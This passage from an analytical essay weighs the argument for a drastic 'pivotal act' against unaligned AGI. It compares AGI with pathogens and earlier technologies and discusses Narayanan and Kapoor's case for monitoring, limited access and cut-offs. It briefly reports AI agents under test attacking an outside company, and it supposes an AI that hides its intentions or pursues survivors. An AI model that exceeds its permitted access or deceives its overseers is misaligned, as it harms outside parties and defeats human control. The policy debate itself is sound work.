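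None of the four earlier technologies meets all five conditions, so the parity objection doesn't refute the strongest version of the argument. But AGI clearly meets only two of them, as did computer attack tools and industrialization, which the world survived without anything like a pivotal act. The case for treating AGI differently therefore depends on whether it meets the three disputed conditions. Someone who gave each of these an even chance would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent if they were independent, and at 50 per cent if either all of them held or none did. They are probably connected, since an AI able to devastate civilization alone would presumably also be good at defeating defenses and hiding its intentions.

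### Accepting drastic action against every such technology

A defender can answer the parity objection by accepting drastic action wherever the conditions hold. Bostrom comes close to this. He doesn't single out AGI, and his remedies of intensive policing and global governance would apply to any black ball. He suggests, for example, that a discovery in synthetic biology might suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. But he doesn't call for drastic action in general, because he treats the danger as only one reason among others.

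A commenter who replied to Christiano was tempted to go further and say that people should have developed technology more deliberately all along. The commenter argued that progress has made life better partly by luck, since someone might have found a way for a small group to destroy the world, or birth rates might have stayed high enough for population growth to consume the gains. The commenter asked why people should not accept slower progress if the present course carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and slowing down would reduce it to 10 or 1 per cent.

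This answer is consistent, but it means accepting an enormous number of deaths. In 1800 more than 40 per cent of children died before the age of five, compared with about 4 per cent today. With roughly 130 million births a year, that difference is about 50 million lives a year. Industry explains only part of the decline, but a policy that delayed modern medicine and sanitation by even a decade would have killed more people than most wars.

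The policy would also never end. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments did not have to rebuild the controls on nuclear weapons every few years, whereas AI won't be the last powerful digital technology. They expect a special regime for "abnormal" technologies to permanently expand government power over what people may build, publish and study. A defender who accepts drastic action in every such case also gives up the idea that a single pivotal act against unaligned AGI would make the world safe.

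### Finding a difference that matters

AGI might be the first technology that could devastate civilization through one careless use and that ordinary, well-meaning organizations badly want to build. Neither self-replication nor profit can be the whole difference between AGI and everything else, because pathogens also replicate themselves and factories were also profitable.

The combination would greatly increase the risk. Suppose that 10,000 groups could build a technology capable of devastating civilization. If nobody gains by building it, and only one group in a million would do so out of malice, the chance that any of them builds it is about 1 per cent. If it is profitable and a fifth of the groups build it, there will be 2,000 builders. Even if each has only an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control, we would expect 20 disasters, and the chance of having none would be about one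 in 500 million.

Anyone who relies on this difference has to show that losing control of one AGI could devastate civilization. If the worst result were a stolen database or a week without electricity, 20 such disasters would do serious harm, but people would learn from them how to build AGI safely.

The journalist Derek Thompson sets AI apart in a different way. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he accepts that its effects on jobs have been normal so far, but argues that it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary rules about what companies may sell.

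Earlier products also caused unexpected harm. Nielsen mentions leaded gasoline and asbestos, which governments may ban without banning the basic research that led to them. Unexpected harm is a good reason to test products and to be able to withdraw them. It would be a reason to stop everyone from building them only if the first surprise could be fatal, so the difference Thompson draws also depends on whether one use is enough to destroy the world.

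A difference must also be large enough to support the conclusion people draw from it. The differences Christiano identifies would justify months of delay, or keeping AI out of armies until it is reliable. They are far too small to justify one developer destroying everyone else's computers.

### Ordinary regulation instead of a pivotal act

The remaining reply is to keep some of the worry and give up the drastic conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world while people remained in control of them. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species.

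They expect the transformation to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and then people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners rearranged their buildings around production lines. This is a strong argument about the economy but a weak one about attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything, as the two acknowledge in their 2026 essay.

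Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capable AI becomes dangerous only if it acquires power. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power, so he wants to ensure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in controlling a system's goals and would limit its power instead. They would audit and monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

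They say much the same about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse bad requests will never be reliable. Email filters, browser protections and training for recipients work better. These defenses would also give some protection against an AI that caused harm on its own initiative.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far enough to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be sent back to the workshop long before anyone gave it an important job. The Hugging Face attack counts against this argument. The tests exposed the agents' recklessness, but the agents attacked an outside company during those tests, before anyone had trusted them with real work.

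They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations resolved the question. But observing the asteroid did not make a collision more likely, and astronomers had years to do it. Researchers learn about advanced AI mainly by building it, and if catastrophe comes without warning, they might find out that the risk was real only when it happens.

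"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience over nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few organizations. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the paper estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. As costs fell, a government trying to stop the spread would need increasingly draconian measures. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. If everyone relied on one company's model, a flaw in that model would expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

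Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all start from the same falling costs and agree that governments can't contain AGI for long. Yudkowsky concludes that something more powerful than governments must contain it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can for long, so people should prepare to live with it. They disagree mainly about whether people could live with it, which depends on whether a single use is enough to destroy the world and whether defense can keep up.

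Their 2026 essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. A pivotal act would do all three to the greatest possible degree. Export controls on chips, which they consider modest, do so to a much lesser degree.

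This reply has drawbacks, some of which they admit. Resilience requires many agencies and companies to cooperate, and the two don't think the American government is good at that. Governments have neglected protection against pandemics for years, so a plan that relies on them to do better may fail simply because they don't. Some of the proposed measures, such as releasing models for anyone to download, could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The two recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied it.

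They also describe what they consider the median outcome, while the AGI proliferation argument is about one of the worst. They could be right about the most likely future even if there were a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They reply that such probabilities have no sound basis, since there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but a government that ignores the danger is still betting that it is small. They also leave out military AI, which is where Christiano sees the key difference from industrialization.

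*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, want it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether AI is a normal technology.

### Engineered pathogens

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for anyone who wants drastic action against AGI alone. A pathogen can spread by itself from one release, and some of the costs of making one are falling. Supporters of this view have to explain why policing is enough for pathogens but not for AGI or, if it isn't enough for pathogens, why they single out AGI.

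Suppose first that policing is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should check orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same controls work wherever an attacker got the instructions. This doesn't follow, because better advice from AI could increase the number of attackers the controls have to stop. But if the controls did work, a technology could be cheap, self-spreading and deadly without anyone needing a pivotal act to contain it.

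A defender of the AGI argument can reply that the police would face far more attempts to build AGI than to release a pathogen. Suppose they stop 99 per cent of both. If someone tries to release a pathogen once every ten years, one attempt succeeds every thousand years on average. If 200 groups try to build AGI each year, two succeed every year. Even if each success had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be one every 50 years on average.

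But people who build AGI for profit are also easier to deter. The threat of punishment doesn't stop the apocalyptic residual, but company directors fear fines and prison, and investors want their money back. If the law deterred 95 per cent of the 200 groups, ten would remain, and the police would miss one every ten years. With the same 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average wait would be a thousand years, the same as for pathogens. The profit motive therefore makes AGI harder to contain only if governments won't forbid it, or if the rewards are so great that builders ignore the law.

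If policing isn't enough to stop engineered pathogens, an act that stopped only unaligned AGI would leave the world exposed to them. The aligned AI could stop them too, but only by controlling laboratories permanently.

A long halt to AGI would not solve the problem either. Suppose that AGI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if people build it now and 2 per cent if they wait 30 years, and that an aligned AGI would end the danger from pathogens. If pathogens carry a risk of 0.2 per cent a year in the meantime, waiting reduces the total risk from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. If they carry 0.5 per cent a year, waiting raises it to about 16 per cent. Someone who thinks that pathogens are nearly as dangerous as AGI may therefore have reason to want aligned AGI sooner.

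There are still reasons to treat AGI as the more urgent problem. It could pursue the survivors of a first attack, and it could design pathogens itself. The second reason also strengthens the case for resilience, because clean indoor air and stockpiled protective equipment would protect people from a plague whether a person or an AI released it.

### What would have to be true of AGI

The argument applies to AGI but not to the other technologies only if two conditions hold. First, a single unaligned AGI must be able to devastate civilization even if most other AI systems are working for the defenders. If it can't, AGI is like computer attack tools, which do a great deal of damage that people can repair. Second, early failures must be too mild, too well hidden or too easy to ignore for people to learn from them in time. If people can learn from them in time, developers and regulators could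 improve AGI by studying what went wrong, as they did with steam boilers.

For the AGI argument to hold, the cost of building AGI would have to keep falling until inspectors could no longer find the builders, and the rewards would have to outweigh any legal penalty. If the rewards didn't outweigh the penalties, most people who might build AGI by mistake would obey a ban, and the police could concentrate on the few who wouldn't, as they would with pathogens.

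All of this would justify stopping unaligned AGI, but not a pivotal act. Justifying a pivotal act requires two further premises. The first is that governments could not stop unaligned AGI themselves while it was still expensive to build. The second is that somebody could build an AI both powerful enough to stop unaligned AGI and known to be aligned before anyone built an unaligned one.
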